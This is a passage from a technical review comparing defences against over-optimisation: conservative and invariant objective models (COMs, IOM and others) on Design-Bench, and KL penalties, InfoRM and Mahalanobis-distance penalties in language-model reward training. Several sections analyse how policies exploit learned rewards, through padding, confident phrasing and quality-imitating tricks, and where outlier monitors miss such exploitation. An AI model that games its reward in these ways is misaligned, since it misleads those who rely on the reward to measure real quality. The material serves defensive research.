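√((s₁² + s₂²)/5)

With so few runs, a gap is convincing only if it is at least about 2.5 times its standard error. IOM's lead on Ant is four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Its leads on the superconductor and hopping-robot tasks are 2.8 and 2.7 times their standard errors, just above that threshold.

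Averaged over the four tasks, IOM scored 1.22 and COMs 1.10. The hopping robot task again has the largest effect on the overall result, accounting for four-fifths of that difference.

### Limits of the 2022 comparison

Qi and colleagues ran IOM themselves but took the COMs scores from Design-Bench. They built IOM on the published code for COMs and kept most of its settings, so IOM's lead is less likely to come from better engineering.

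The choice of λ, the weight on matching, is a more serious problem. Qi and colleagues tried seven values between 0.1 and 100 and chose one using the true scores of the resulting designs, which an engineer with only a dataset could not do. Choosing this way can also inflate the reported scores, because the winning value may have scored best partly by chance. The effect is probably modest, since all four tasks had to share one value. They note that earlier methods used the same procedure.

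The comparison also covers only the best of 128 designs, so it says little about IOM's typical design.

Other methods did better than both IOM and COMs on some tasks. RoMA trains the learned objective to be smooth and keeps adjusting it during the search so that it stays smooth around the current design. It scored 0.562 on superconductors and 1.036 on D'Kitty, beating both methods, but IOM beat it on Ant and the hopping robot. Plain gradient ascent also scored slightly above IOM on superconductors, but the difference is well within the noise.

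IOM also did better than a pessimistic method on the three tasks where both have scores. The pessimistic method fits a Gaussian process, a model that estimates the uncertainty of each of its predictions, and searches for the design with the highest lower confidence bound. The pessimistic method scored 0.765 on Ant, 0.871 on D'Kitty and 1.736 on the hopping robot.

Qi and colleagues conclude that invariance can prevent overestimation without conservatism, and adding a conservative term to IOM did not improve its overall score. But they caution that "this result does not mean that invariance will always be better than conservatism", and they leave it to later work to determine when it is.

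### Does conservatism distort the learned objective?

Qi and colleagues suspect that COMs did worse because pushing predictions up and down distorts the learned objective. On Ant and the hopping robot, they measured the average squared prediction error on the dataset and the average squared length of the gradient, which reflects how steeply the prediction changes around measured designs. COMs had the larger error and the steeper gradient on both tasks.

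The earlier example of two kinds of design shows how this can happen. Suppose that kind A is still more common in the dataset and kind B is still more common among the endpoints, but A has a true score of 50 and B a true score of 60. With α = 10 and fixed endpoints, the COMs loss is smallest when the model predicts 56.7 for A and 40 for B. The mean squared error on the dataset is then 133, and the model ranks A above B, although B is better. The order stays correct only if α is below 3.75.

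IOM can also go wrong here by merging the two kinds, but its squared error is then only 18.75, and it treats them as equal instead of reversing their order. A small enough λ avoids this mistake, whereas COMs shift the predictions at any positive α, though only slightly when α is small.

The steeper gradient also follows from the method. COMs raise the prediction at a measured design and lower it at the end of a short search from that design, so the prediction has to change quickly between the two points. At a fixed step size, a steeper gradient makes each search step longer.

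These measurements fit the explanation but do not establish it. They cover two tasks, and IOM scored higher on both. D'Kitty would have been a useful check because the methods tied there, so distortion should differ little if the explanation is right. The paper's main text also describes IOM's functions as generalising better, but the appendix defines the error as an average over the training data, which cannot show generalisation.

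Low prediction error is also not enough to produce good designs, since plain regression minimises only that error and did far worse than COMs on Ant. Distortion could therefore explain the difference between IOM and COMs, if at all, only among models that already prevent the worst exploitation. A stronger test would be to vary α, measure the distortion at each value, and check whether the designs' true scores fall as distortion increases.

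### Later scores reverse the order

*Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (September 2026) compares 25 methods on five tasks, with eight runs per method. COMs did better than IOM on four of the tasks. The five tasks include two DNA tasks but not the hopping robot.

| Task | IOM | COMs | Higher score | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superconductor | 0.491 ± 0.034 | 0.460 ± 0.040 | IOM by 0.031 | 0.019 |
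| Ant | 0.889 ± 0.034 | 0.916 ± 0.026 | COMs by 0.027 | 0.015 |
| D'Kitty | 0.928 ± 0.008 | 0.949 ± 0.016 | COMs by 0.021 | 0.006 |
| TF Bind 8 | 0.925 ± 0.054 | 0.953 ± 0.038 | COMs by 0.028 | 0.023 |
| TF Bind 10 | 0.628 ± 0.036 | 0.644 ± 0.052 | COMs by 0.016 | 0.022 |

Only the gap on D'Kitty is clearly larger than the noise, so these scores are better evidence that IOM has no general lead over COMs than that COMs have one over IOM.

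The changes in scores since 2022 are more striking than the gaps between methods. On Ant, IOM's score fell from 0.977 to 0.889, a drop almost ten times the standard deviation between runs that Qi and colleagues reported. COMs fell from 0.944 to 0.916 on the same task, and RoMA from 0.875 to 0.430. On D'Kitty, RoMA fell from 1.036 to 0.767 and lost its lead over IOM.

The later figures for all three methods come from one 2025 study of learning to rank, so they count as only one additional set of measurements. A different choice of λ may explain IOM's lower scores, since Qi and colleagues found that its results depend heavily on this setting. Results for the same method can differ far more between studies than between runs of one study, so a standard error calculated from runs alone makes a lead look more certain than it is. This applies to IOM's 2022 lead on Ant as much as to the later lead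 for COMs.

The next table compares the three highest-ranked methods with COMs, IOM and plain ascent. The mean rank comes from the September 2026 comparison, and the last column is the simple average of each method's five scores.

| Method | Mean rank among 25 | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| UGTL | 3.1 | 0.816 |
| LTR | 4.8 | 0.804 |
| BDI | 5.9 | 0.809 |
| COMs | 10.3 | 0.784 |
| Plain gradient ascent | 12.0 | 0.650 |
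| IOM | 14.1 | 0.772 |

COMs are eighth by mean rank and IOM is fourteenth, below plain ascent. But losing by 0.001 affects a method's rank as much as losing by 0.6. Plain ascent does well on superconductors and DNA but very badly on Ant, where it scores 0.273. IOM is usually slightly behind the leaders and never as far behind as plain ascent is on Ant, so an engineer who doesn't know which kind of task they have would have good reason to prefer IOM.

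Averages can also mislead. CMA-ES has the highest average in the table, 0.897, but its mean rank is 12.2. Its average is high because it scored 1.712 on Ant, with a standard deviation of 0.754 between runs.

### Learning the order of designs instead of their scores

LTR, the second-ranked method, trains the learned objective to put designs in the right order rather than to predict their scores. *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Lyu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) explains why this might help. If a model predicted every score 20 points too low, its average squared error would be 400, but the search would choose the same designs as it would with correct scores. A much smaller error can do much more harm if it ranks a poor design above an excellent one.

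They define the ranking error as the probability that a model fails to score a near-optimal design above a clearly worse one. If the true scores of two such designs always differ by at least γ, then

ranking error ≤ (4/γ²) · (squared error on near-optimal designs + squared error on the rest)

Suppose γ is 0.1. If the typical prediction error is also 0.1, the right-hand side is 8, which doesn't constrain a probability because probabilities never exceed 1. If the typical error is 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.08. Accurate prediction therefore guarantees a good ranking only when the errors are small compared with the differences between designs. Small errors are hardest to achieve for near-optimal designs, which are usually missing from the data.

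Lyu and colleagues also derive a bound for models trained directly on rankings and conclude that ranking has a stronger guarantee than regression. The two bounds are not quite comparable, so the case for ranking is mostly empirical. The ranking bound includes a term for the difference between the training pairs and the pairs that matter, which the regression bound lacks because its proof treats the training designs as if half of them were near-optimal.

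Their own method, distribution-aware ranking (DAR), divides the dataset into high-scoring and lower-scoring designs. In 90 per cent of the training pairs, one design comes from each group, and in the rest both are high-scoring. If x₁ is the better design, the loss for the pair is

max(0, 0.4 − (f̂(x₁) − f̂(x₂)))

A model that scores the better design 0.1 higher has a loss of 0.3, and one that scores it at least 0.4 higher has no loss. The search then uses ordinary gradient ascent from the high-scoring designs. The loss does not lower the scores of unfamiliar designs or match their features to the data.

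The main Design-Bench comparison by Lyu and colleagues covers methods published since 2024, so it includes neither COMs nor IOM. DAR had the best average rank of the seven methods, at 1.6, followed by the 2025 ranking method at 2.6 and ROOT at 3.0. ROOT learns to turn low-scoring designs into high-scoring ones. DAR scored 0.941 on Ant, 0.959 on D'Kitty, 0.506 on superconductors, 0.988 on TF Bind 8 and 0.686 on TF Bind 10. These scores are all higher than the September 2026 figures for COMs and IOM, although DAR's lead over IOM on superconductors is small, and comparing results from two studies is risky for the reasons above.

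Searching outside the data remains difficult with ranking. The bound that Lyu and colleagues prove gets weaker as the best designs get further from the dataset. They also trained models on the worst 60 per cent of points from Branin, a standard test function with two inputs. DAR made fewer ranking errors than regression or the 2025 ranking method, but all three made more errors on points further from the data.

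### Learning from sequences of improving designs

*Rethinking Learnability* introduces UGTL, which builds sequences of 64 measured designs whose scores tend to improve. It does not search on a learned objective. Each sequence starts with a design from the worst-scoring fifth of the dataset, and each step moves to one of the 20 nearest designs that score at least nearly as well as the best so far. UGTL favours steps in the direction that an ensemble of ten models predicts will improve the score, but less strongly where the models disagree.

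A diffusion model then learns to generate such sequences for a given final score. To find new designs, UGTL sets the final score above the best in the dataset and fixes the first 32 designs of each new sequence to measured ones. Of the designs that follow, it keeps the 2,048 with the highest predicted scores, groups them into 128 clusters and proposes the design with the highest predicted score in each.

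Like conservative methods, UGTL aims to stay close to what the data supports, but it uses examples of local improvement instead of penalising designs' scores. The clustering also suits how Design-Bench measures success. It raised the average score on all five tasks compared with taking the 128 highest predictions, because varied proposals are more likely to include one excellent design.

UGTL, LTR and DAR come from overlapping groups of researchers, and both 2026 comparisons rank the researchers' own new method first. An independent comparison would make the ranking more reliable, but it would also need to include the hopping robot task, where IOM had its largest lead over COMs and where designs have far more dimensions than in the other tasks.

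### Invariant reward models and the KL penalty

The language-model experiments described earlier are harder to use for comparing the families, since most compare methods within one family. Combining their results would not rank the families either, because the tasks, policies and measures differ.

An experimenter who replaces the reward model with an invariant one may well leave the KL penalty in place. If the invariant model then does better, this shows that invariance adds something to conservatism, but not that invariance could replace it.

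The difference can be large when a reward model has errors both within the data and outside it. In the earlier notation, suppose the true value is q − q²/4 − 0.2l. The standard reward model gives q + 2l, and the invariant one gives q. Both are wrong about very high values of q, but only the standard model rewards length. The table shows the true gain of the KL-penalised optimum.

| KL divergence | Standard reward model | Invariant reward model |
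|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.34 | 1.00 |
| 18 | −0.19 | −3.00 |

The invariant reward model does much better under a strong penalty but much worse under a weak one. Because the policy's divergence no longer comes partly from changes in length, a weak penalty lets the policy move q by 6 instead of 2.7, far into the region where the learned reward is wrong.

The result also depends on what the experimenter holds constant. At β = 0.37, the standard reward model reaches a divergence of 18, while the invariant reward model reaches only 3.6, with a true gain of 0.88. The comparison therefore favours the invariant model at equal β but the standard model at equal divergence. An experiment that reports only a win rate at one β could not show this reversal.

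To compare the defences as alternatives, experimenters would need to train policies against both the standard and the invariant reward models, with and without the KL penalty, and report each policy's true reward and divergence. The invariant reward model would be an alternative to the penalty if training against it without the penalty raised the true reward about as much as training against the standard model with the penalty.

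## Can either defence be tuned without the true objective?

The threshold τ in COMs, the matching weight λ in IOM and the coefficient β in the KL penalty control how strongly each method acts. A poor value can let exploitation continue or prevent any improvement. The direct way to find a good value is to score the optimised outputs with the true objective, but in offline design nobody can do this until the search is over. In language-model training, people can judge only a limited number of outputs.

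### Why held-out accuracy is not enough

Engineers usually tune a model by choosing the setting with the lowest prediction error on held-back data, called a validation set. Tuning these defences this way tends to turn them off. In the earlier example where designs of kinds A and B all score 50, COMs shift the predictions for measured designs, and the mean squared error is 1.33α². This is lowest at α = 0, which is plain regression.

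A validation set may also contain none of the designs that the model overrates. Suppose a model overrates one design in every 10,000 by 50 points and predicts the rest perfectly. A validation set of 1,000 designs has a 90 per cent chance of containing none of the overrated ones. On a much larger set, the mean squared error would be only 0.25, yet a thorough search for the highest prediction would probably end at an overrated design.

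An engineer could instead hold back the highest-scoring designs and check whether a model trained on the rest ranks them highly. This is a better test of extrapolation, but it covers only measured designs, so it can't show whether the model wrongly gives high scores to others.

### Functions that can be learned but not optimised from samples

Balkanski, Singer and colleagues proved that a model can be accurate on average and still be useless for optimisation. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* reviews their results for three classes of problem, including the maximum coverage problem described earlier. In each class, a model can learn the function accurately on average from a manageable number of samples, and an algorithm given the function itself can optimise it efficiently.

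| Problem | Guarantee when the function is known | Best possible guarantee from samples |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum coverage | at least 63% of the best coverage | a share that shrinks towards zero as the problem grows |
| Minimising a submodular function | the exact minimum | no closer than about 0.5 above the minimum |
| Minimising a convex function | as close to the minimum as desired | no closer than about 0.5 above the minimum |

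A submodular function scores sets of items, and adding an item raises the score less when the set is already large. A convex function is shaped like a bowl, so moving downhill always leads to the minimum. The convex result holds even if the function is strongly curved everywhere and its slope is bounded. In the last two rows, all scores lie between 0 and 1, so an error of 0.5 is half the range.

The proofs use functions that depend on a hidden division of the variables into groups. Typical samples are enough to learn the value of almost every solution, but not the division, which determines the best one. As a simpler example with the same structure, suppose a design consists of 100 switches, 50 of which form a hidden group. A design scores 1 if at least 40 switches in the group are on and at most 10 of the others are, and it scores 0.5 otherwise. Anyone who knows the group can find a perfect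 design immediately. But only about one random design in seven billion scores 1, so a dataset of a million random designs would almost certainly contain none. A model that always predicts 0.5 would then have no validation error, but it wouldn't help find a better design.

A defence combined with a tuning rule is still an algorithm that receives only samples, so the same limits apply to it. No tuning rule works on every problem, and any rule that works does so because the problem has helpful structure. These limits are worst-case results, and real design problems may well have such structure.

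Lyu and colleagues make a related claim that no offline method can avoid over-optimistic predictions when the best designs are too far from the data. Their theorem doesn't prove this, because it gives only an upper bound on the ranking error, and a large upper bound allows a large error without requiring one. An engineer also can't measure how far the best designs are from the data without knowing where those designs are.

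### Accuracy along the search path

The remedy in *Rethinking Learnability*, mentioned earlier for maximum coverage, requires the learned objective f̂ to be accurate only at the points that the optimiser evaluates when it runs on f̂:

(1 − e) · f(x) ≤ f̂(x) ≤ (1 + e) · f(x)

Here e is the largest relative error allowed. The table gives the share of the best possible coverage that the paper's formula guarantees for greedy searches that choose 10 or 100 sets.

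| Largest error e | 10 choices | 100 choices |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65% | 63% |
| 1% | 59% | 31% |
| 10% | 30% | 4% |

Small errors compound, so a longer search needs a more accurate model. The guarantee for gradient methods instead requires accurate gradients at the points the search visits, and it covers only convex functions. Objectives in robot or materials design are generally not convex.

This supports training on designs the optimiser produces, as COMs and IOM both do. But neither method has true scores for those designs, so neither can make its predictions accurate there. An over-conservative model can violate the gradient condition even at a measured design, because it has a small peak there, where its gradient is zero, while the true objective may still be rising.

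The condition is also hard to use for tuning. Changing τ or λ changes the predictions and therefore the path, so accuracy on the old path is weak evidence of accuracy on the new one. Checking accuracy on the new path would require the true objective.

### One threshold for many tasks

Trabucco and colleagues avoid tuning COMs separately for each task by fixing τ at 0.5 for continuous designs and 2.0 for discrete ones. They choose the step size using only the learned objective, by taking the largest step at which the search still follows the gradient.

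The choice of τ nevertheless relies on true scores from other tasks. Trabucco and colleagues varied τ on the hopping-robot controller and on one DNA task, and plotted the true score at each step of the search. They then found that one fixed value worked across four continuous tasks and another across three discrete tasks. An engineer with a new problem has to assume it resembles these seven. If a design combines continuous measurements with discrete choices, it isn't clear which value to use, and one is four times the other.

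### A two-step rule for IOM

Qi and colleagues propose a way to choose λ for each task from the dataset alone. They train IOM with several values of λ and keep the runs in which the discriminator can barely distinguish the features of optimised designs from those of the dataset. From these they choose the run with the lowest validation error. They also use validation error to decide when to stop training each run.

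The table uses invented results to show how this works for the seven values of λ they tried. A discriminator that cannot separate the two sets has a loss of 0.25. Scores have a standard deviation of 1, so a model that predicts the average for every design has a validation error of about 1.

| λ | Discriminator loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
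| 2 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.98 |

Choosing λ by validation error alone would give λ = 0.1, where the model hardly matches the features, while choosing it by matching alone would give λ = 100, where the model predicts almost the same score for every design. If the rule keeps the three best-matched runs, it selects λ = 5.

Qi and colleagues give the share of runs to keep as 15 per cent in the main text, where they describe it as three runs out of seven, and as 45 per cent in the appendix. Three out of seven is 43 per cent, so the appendix is probably right. The difference would matter in the table, because 15 per cent of seven runs is about one run, and the rule would then select λ = 100. In their experiments, however, the average result over all tasks was not very sensitive to this share. They also give the ideal discriminator loss as both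 0.25 and 0.5, perhaps because one figure averages the losses on the two sets and the other adds them.

Qi and colleagues justify the rule by their performance bound, since validation error and feature discrepancy are two of its terms. But the bound also includes the predicted gain, which the rule omits. The rule would therefore rank two runs with the same error and discrepancy equally, even if one had a much larger predicted gain.

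The rule can also accept a bad model. In the earlier counterexample, the features matched perfectly and both the discrepancy and the validation error were zero, but every prediction for an optimised design was wrong. If the discriminator is poorly trained, its loss can be close to 0.25 even when the features differ. And because the rule keeps a fixed share of runs, some always pass, however poor the matching.

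### The measured cost of tuning offline

Qi and colleagues measured how much performance each method lost when they chose its settings with an offline rule instead of the true scores of the optimised designs. Averaged over the four Design-Bench tasks, every method lost some, and IOM with the two-step rule lost the least. IOM lost more when tuned by validation error alone or feature matching alone. COMs also lost more, whether tuned by validation error, by the size of the conservative penalty term, or by both in turn. Plain gradient ascent tuned by validation error also lost a significant amount.

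IOM's advantage may arise because feature matching has a known target. Whatever the task, the discriminator should do no better than guessing. COMs have no equivalent target, because how far to lower the predictions depends on the true scores, which are unknown.

This comparison does not show that COMs are worse in practice. None of the offline rules for COMs was the fixed τ that Trabucco and colleagues recommend. Each loss is also measured against the method's own best result, so a method with a larger loss could still produce better designs. That best result came from a single setting shared by all tasks. Using the true objective to choose a separate setting for each task could have given a better result, which would make the loss from offline tuning larger.

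### Choosing β or the stopping point for a language model

Engineers who train language models usually have some access to human judgement between runs. They commonly train with several values of β, save the policy at intervals, and ask people or a strong language model to compare its answers with reference answers. Some training software instead adjusts β to keep the divergence near a target. This makes the setting less dependent on the scale of the rewards, much as τ does in COMs, but someone still has to choose the target. If trusted scores are available for the reference policy's responses, the covariance formula from Monteiro Paes and colleagues can narrow the range of β before training.

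The comparisons are subject to the selection error described at the start. With 100 comparisons, a win rate near 50 per cent has a standard error of 5 points. If ten saved policies all have a true win rate of 50 per cent, the highest measured win rate will average about 58 per cent. The engineer therefore needs fresh comparisons to check the chosen policy, and reducing the standard error to one point takes about 2,500 of them.

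More comparisons don't help if the judge shares the reward model's error. In the original length example, the learned reward is q + 2l, and the true gain is −0.6/β. A judge who values answers at q + 0.5l would see a gain of 2/β, and so would always prefer the weakest penalty, which gives the worst policy.

The best β can also depend on the type of prompt. Miao and colleagues used GPT-4 to compare an InfoRM-trained policy with policies trained on a standard reward model, with and without a KL penalty. The table gives the InfoRM policy's win and loss percentages with Llama3-8B as the underlying model.

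| Opponent | Helpfulness prompts: won, lost | Harmlessness prompts: won, lost |
|---|---|---|
| No KL penalty | 40.5, 20.1 | 69.2, 6.5 |
| KL penalty | 63.1, 12.1 | 25.1, 27.3 |

The penalty seems to have made the standard policy less helpful but much less harmful. An engineer choosing one β for both kinds of prompt has to decide how much helpfulness to give up, which no measure of over-optimisation can determine.

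### Outliers as a warning signal

Miao and colleagues also propose a warning signal that needs no judge during training. They found that responses which exploit the reward model have unusual representations in InfoRM. To measure this, they compute the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of the representations of the reference policy's responses. The Mahalanobis distance of a new response with representation s is

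D = √((s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ))

This distance gives more weight to deviations in directions where the reference responses vary little. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 0.2. A response that differs from the mean by 1 in only the first feature has a distance of 1, while one that differs by 1 in only the second has a distance of 5.

If the reference representations are normally distributed, D² follows a chi-squared distribution, which gives the probability that an ordinary response would be at least as far away. Miao and colleagues flag a response when this probability is below a threshold such as 1 per cent, and call the share of responses flagged the Mahalanobis outlier probability (MOP). They propose using MOP to choose training settings and to stop training when exploitation becomes severe.

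They report the pattern for four language models on 15 datasets. GPT-4 identified the exploiting responses by looking for common forms of exploitation. These responses were consistently far from the reference responses, while the policy's other responses stayed close. The evidence is weaker for exploits that GPT-4 would not recognise, because the comparison includes them among the normal responses.

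The signal also depends on the representation. Suppose the two features were quality and length, as in the earlier example. At a KL divergence of 2, a policy trained on q + 2l would have about 20 per cent of its responses flagged, compared with 1 per cent for the reference policy. A policy trained on quality alone would also have about 20 per cent flagged, although all of its improvement was real. Miao and colleagues found evidence that InfoRM separates exploitation from improvement better than this, but did not find the same pattern in standard reward models. An engineer using another reward model would therefore need to check the signal against human judgements before relying on it. Even with InfoRM, it would be sensible to have people read some of the flagged responses before stopping a run.

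## Combining the two: penalties measured in a learned representation

An engineer can also combine conservatism and invariance. One reason to try this is that, in the earlier example with both kinds of error, the invariant reward model did well only under a strong KL penalty. Conservatism can be applied to the learned objective's predictions or to the optimiser, and the evidence is better for applying it to the optimiser.

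### Adding a conservative term to IOM

Qi and colleagues tried the first option in a variant called IOM-C, which trains the learned objective with both the matching term and COMs' conservative term. They kept COMs' starting weight, α = 0.3. The table gives best-of-128 scores over five runs.

| Task | IOM | IOM-C | Change | Standard error of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superconductor | 0.504 ± 0.040 | 0.511 ± 0.037 | +0.007 | 0.024 |
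| Ant | 0.977 ± 0.009 | 0.966 ± 0.012 | −0.011 | 0.007 |
| D'Kitty | 0.949 ± 0.010 | 0.940 ± 0.007 | −0.009 | 0.005 |
| Hopping-robot controller | 2.444 ± 0.080 | 1.482 ± 0.650 | −0.962 | 0.293 |

The first three changes are within the noise. On the hopping robot, the score fell by 3.3 standard errors. If scores are normally distributed, a gap that large would arise by chance about 3 per cent of the time on one task, and about 11 per cent of the time on at least one of four. The true drop could plausibly be anywhere from 0.15 to 1.8. So the conservative term probably lowered the score on this task, but five runs are too few to estimate precisely by how much.

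The increase in spread is better established than the fall in the average. IOM-C's variance was 66 times IOM's, which under the same assumption would happen by chance only about once in a thousand comparisons. The published figures don't show the individual runs. Two runs near 2.2 and three near 1.0 would produce almost the published average and spread, as would five runs spaced evenly from 0.7 to 2.3. In the first case, an engineer could recover most of the lost score by repeating the method and testing designs from every run. In the second, the conservative term would have weakened nearly every run.

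One possible cause is a conflict between the two terms, although this is inferred from the loss functions and the experiment did not test it. In the earlier example, designs of kinds A and B all score 50, and B is more common among the optimiser's endpoints than in the dataset. Giving both kinds the same features lowers the matching term without reducing accuracy, because they are equally good. The conservative term can lower the loss only if the model predicts less for B than for A, which requires different features for the two kinds. With α fixed at 10, keeping the features different lowers the COMs loss by about 67 and raises the matching term by 0.5λ, so the model keeps them different unless λ exceeds about 133. If the features match, the average prediction is the same for the endpoints and the dataset, and the conservative term has no effect.

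### Penalising unusual features

This conflict doesn't arise if the conservative part acts on the optimiser and leaves the learned objective unchanged. Miao and colleagues do this for language models with a penalty called information bottleneck latent (IBL) regularisation. During training, they subtract from the reward the same Mahalanobis distance that they use as a warning signal. The policy learns to maximise r − γD, where r is InfoRM's reward, D is the response's distance, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. InfoRM's bottleneck compresses each response to a vector s of 128 or 256 features. As before, D uses the covariance matrix Σ of those features over responses from the reference policy.

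In the earlier example of two features with variances of 1 and 0.04, a move of one unit has a distance of 1 along the first feature and 5 along the second. With γ = 0.1, the penalties are 0.1 and 0.5. If either move would raise InfoRM's reward by 0.3, only the move along the first feature would still increase the reward after the penalty.

A given move adds less to the penalty when there are many features, because distances combine as squares. With 128 features, a typical response from the reference policy has an average squared distance of 128, so its distance is about 11.3. Moving it one unit in the narrow feature raises the distance to about 12.4, which adds 0.11 to the penalty instead of 0.5. The same move in the wide feature adds only 0.004. The penalty is therefore weaker than the two-feature example suggests, but more selective. It also favours uniform responses, since a policy whose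 responses were all at the mean would reduce its penalty by about 1.1 points per response.

Miao and colleagues' main argument for IBL over the KL penalty is that IBL leaves the policy freer to explore. A KL penalty applies to every change in the probabilities of words, whereas under IBL a policy can reword its answers without being penalised if their features stay the same. The IBL penalty also doesn't require running the reference policy at each step, because the reward model already computes the features.

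The scaling by covariance seems to be essential. Miao and colleagues compared three measures of distance in InfoRM's representation on one set of instructions. Mahalanobis distance clearly separated exploiting responses from the rest, but the two groups overlapped heavily under Euclidean distance, and cosine distance was close to zero for nearly every response. This suggests that exploiting responses differ from ordinary ones mainly in directions where ordinary responses vary little.

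### The link to pessimism

Miao and colleagues derive the same penalty from pessimism for a simplified reward model, whose reward is a weighted sum of the features, θᵀs. The preference data gives an estimate θ̂ of the weights, and the true weights should lie in a region around it:

(θ − θ̂)ᵀ Σ (θ − θ̂) ≤ B

A pessimist scores each response with whichever weights in this region make its reward lowest. Write θ = θ̂ + Δ, so that the error in the reward is Δᵀs. This equals the product of the vectors Σ^(1/2)Δ and Σ^(−1/2)s, and the product of two vectors is never lower than minus the product of their lengths. The first length is at most √B, so the lowest reward is

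θ̂ᵀs − √B · √(sᵀ Σ⁻¹ s)

If s is measured from the mean, the second term is the IBL penalty with γ = √B. In the example with variances of 1 and 0.04, if √B is 0.1, the first weight could be wrong by 0.1 and the second by 0.5. The second weight is less certain because a feature that hardly varies in the data provides little evidence about its weight.

The derivation relies on some doubtful steps. The size of the region depends on how the two responses in each training pair differ. Miao and colleagues replace those differences with the covariance of the reference policy's responses, assuming that the two responses are independent draws from that policy. But two responses to the same prompt tend to be alike. If a feature has a variance of 1 over all responses and a correlation of 0.96 within pairs, its within-pair differences have a variance of 0.08 rather than the 2 expected under independence.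 The penalty then understates the uncertainty about the feature's weight by a factor of five.

The proof also treats choosing the worst weights separately for each response as equivalent to choosing one worst set for the whole policy, but choosing them separately is more cautious. If two equally likely responses lie at +1 and −1 on a feature, an error in that feature's weight cancels out over the policy, but the penalty applies to both responses. The result also doesn't strictly cover InfoRM, which computes the reward with a small nonlinear network. The derivation is best read as an explanation of the penalty's shape, and engineers still have to find γ by experiment.

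Hahami and colleagues (2026) discuss a closely related way to estimate uncertainty, a Bayesian last layer. It treats the final layer's weights as uncertain, which gives each response's reward a normal distribution without an ensemble. Their formula then subtracts the variance divided by 2β. They do not apply this to an invariant reward model, but an engineer could put such a layer on InfoRM's features to combine a robust reward model with pessimism.

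The resulting penalty would grow with the square of the distance, so it would eventually outweigh a reward that rises linearly. Suppose the learned reward rises by 0.3 for each unit of distance D from the mean in some direction. With a linear penalty and γ = 0.1, each further unit adds 0.2 to the penalised reward, so the policy always gains by moving further. If instead the reward's standard deviation is 0.1D and β is 0.1, the penalty is 0.05D² and the penalised reward is highest at D = 3. As with ensembles, this helps only if the variance tracks the model's real uncertainty. Hahami and colleagues point out that ordinary preference training works against this, because it records a 51 per cent preference and a 99 per cent preference as the same label.

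### How much the penalty adds to the bottleneck

Miao and colleagues separated the penalty's contribution from InfoRM's by keeping the reward model the same and changing only the penalty. They ran these comparisons on four language models, with GPT-4 as judge. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the policy trained with InfoRM and IBL won and lost.

| Language model | Against no penalty: helpfulness | Against no penalty: harmlessness | Against a KL penalty: helpfulness | Against a KL penalty: harmlessness |
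|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 28.2, 24.2 | 39.2, 16.3 | 57.0, 13.0 | 30.0, 24.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 31.5, 19.4 | 42.0, 20.3 | 50.7, 15.9 | 33.3, 27.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.5, 28.1 | 34.8, 19.6 | 51.2, 17.0 | 31.6, 27.5 |
| Llama3-8B | 25.8, 20.8 | 43.6, 17.9 | 62.4, 16.8 | 32.0, 26.0 |

Compared with no penalty, IBL leads by an average of 21 points on harmlessness prompts but only 6 on helpfulness prompts. This fits the training curves, where InfoRM's win rate declines late in training on harmlessness prompts but not on helpfulness prompts. Compared with the KL penalty, IBL leads by 40 points on helpfulness and about 5 on harmlessness. IBL thus seems to protect about as well as the KL penalty while reducing helpfulness much less. Poor tuning of the KL penalty is unlikely to explain the difference, because Miao and colleagues tried eight strengths, from 0.0001 to 1.

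The gain is smaller where there is less exploitation to prevent. The main experiments trained on equal numbers of helpfulness and harmlessness prompts. When Miao and colleagues used twice as many helpfulness prompts, IBL's lead over training without a penalty was 2 points on helpfulness and 9 on harmlessness.

Adding the IBL penalty also removes a weakness of InfoRM described earlier. With Llama3-8B, InfoRM alone did slightly worse on harmlessness prompts than a standard reward model with a KL penalty. With IBL, it won 42.1 per cent of those comparisons and lost 18.8 per cent.

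These comparisons do not show whether the penalty would work without the bottleneck. Applying the same penalty to the features of a standard reward model would test this, but Miao and colleagues advise against it because outliers in that representation do not reliably correspond to exploitation.

### Features that the representation has discarded

The bottleneck discards information about each response, and the penalty measures distance using only what remains. If the representation has dropped a feature completely, that feature can change by any amount without increasing the measured distance. This objection is an inference from how the method works. Hahami and colleagues describe a similar trade-off in weight averaging, which merges several reward models into one. The merged model is more robust, but merging removes the disagreement between models that a pessimistic method would use.

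The blind spot is mostly harmless for a feature that has no effect on true value. InfoRM computes the reward from the same representation, so the policy can't raise the reward by changing a discarded feature. The feature can still drift if it is correlated with something the reward model favours, as confidence did in the earlier example.

The blind spot does more damage when the representation merges a good feature with a bad one. Suppose quality q has variance 1 under the reference policy, and t, a rarely used trick that imitates quality, is independent of q and has variance 0.04. True value is q, but the representation keeps only the sum q + t, which is also the learned reward. The table compares two ways of raising that reward by 2. The last column gives the KL divergence of a policy that shifts its average by the same amount.

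| Change | True gain | Distance using the sum | Distance using both features | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality rises by 2 | 2 | 1.96 | 2 | 2 |
| Trick rises by 2 | 0 | 1.96 | 10 | 50 |

The penalty on the sum is the same for both changes, so it does not push the policy towards quality. If the representation kept both features, the trick would be five times as distant, and a KL penalty on it would be 25 times as large.

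Results on length suggest that InfoRM's blind spots are only partial. With Llama2-7B, policies trained with InfoRM wrote much shorter answers than those trained with a standard reward model, and adding IBL shortened them further. Because IBL is measured in InfoRM's representation, the representation must have kept some information about length or about other features that padding changes, such as repetition.

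Shrinking a feature in the representation need not reduce its effect on the penalty, because Mahalanobis distance divides by the feature's own spread. Suppose one dimension of the representation is 0.1 times length, with length measured in standard deviations. An answer five standard deviations longer than average then has a distance of 5, the same as without the shrinking. But InfoRM's encoder adds random noise to its features. If the noise in this dimension has a standard deviation of 1, the distance is only about 0.5. So a penalty computed from the encoder's mean output should miss fewer unusual answers than one computed from the noisy features.

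An engineer could look for blind spots before training a policy by adding padding or confident phrases to copies of ordinary responses and having people rate both versions. If the ratings fall but the reward and the distance barely change, neither the reward model nor the penalty will discourage those edits.

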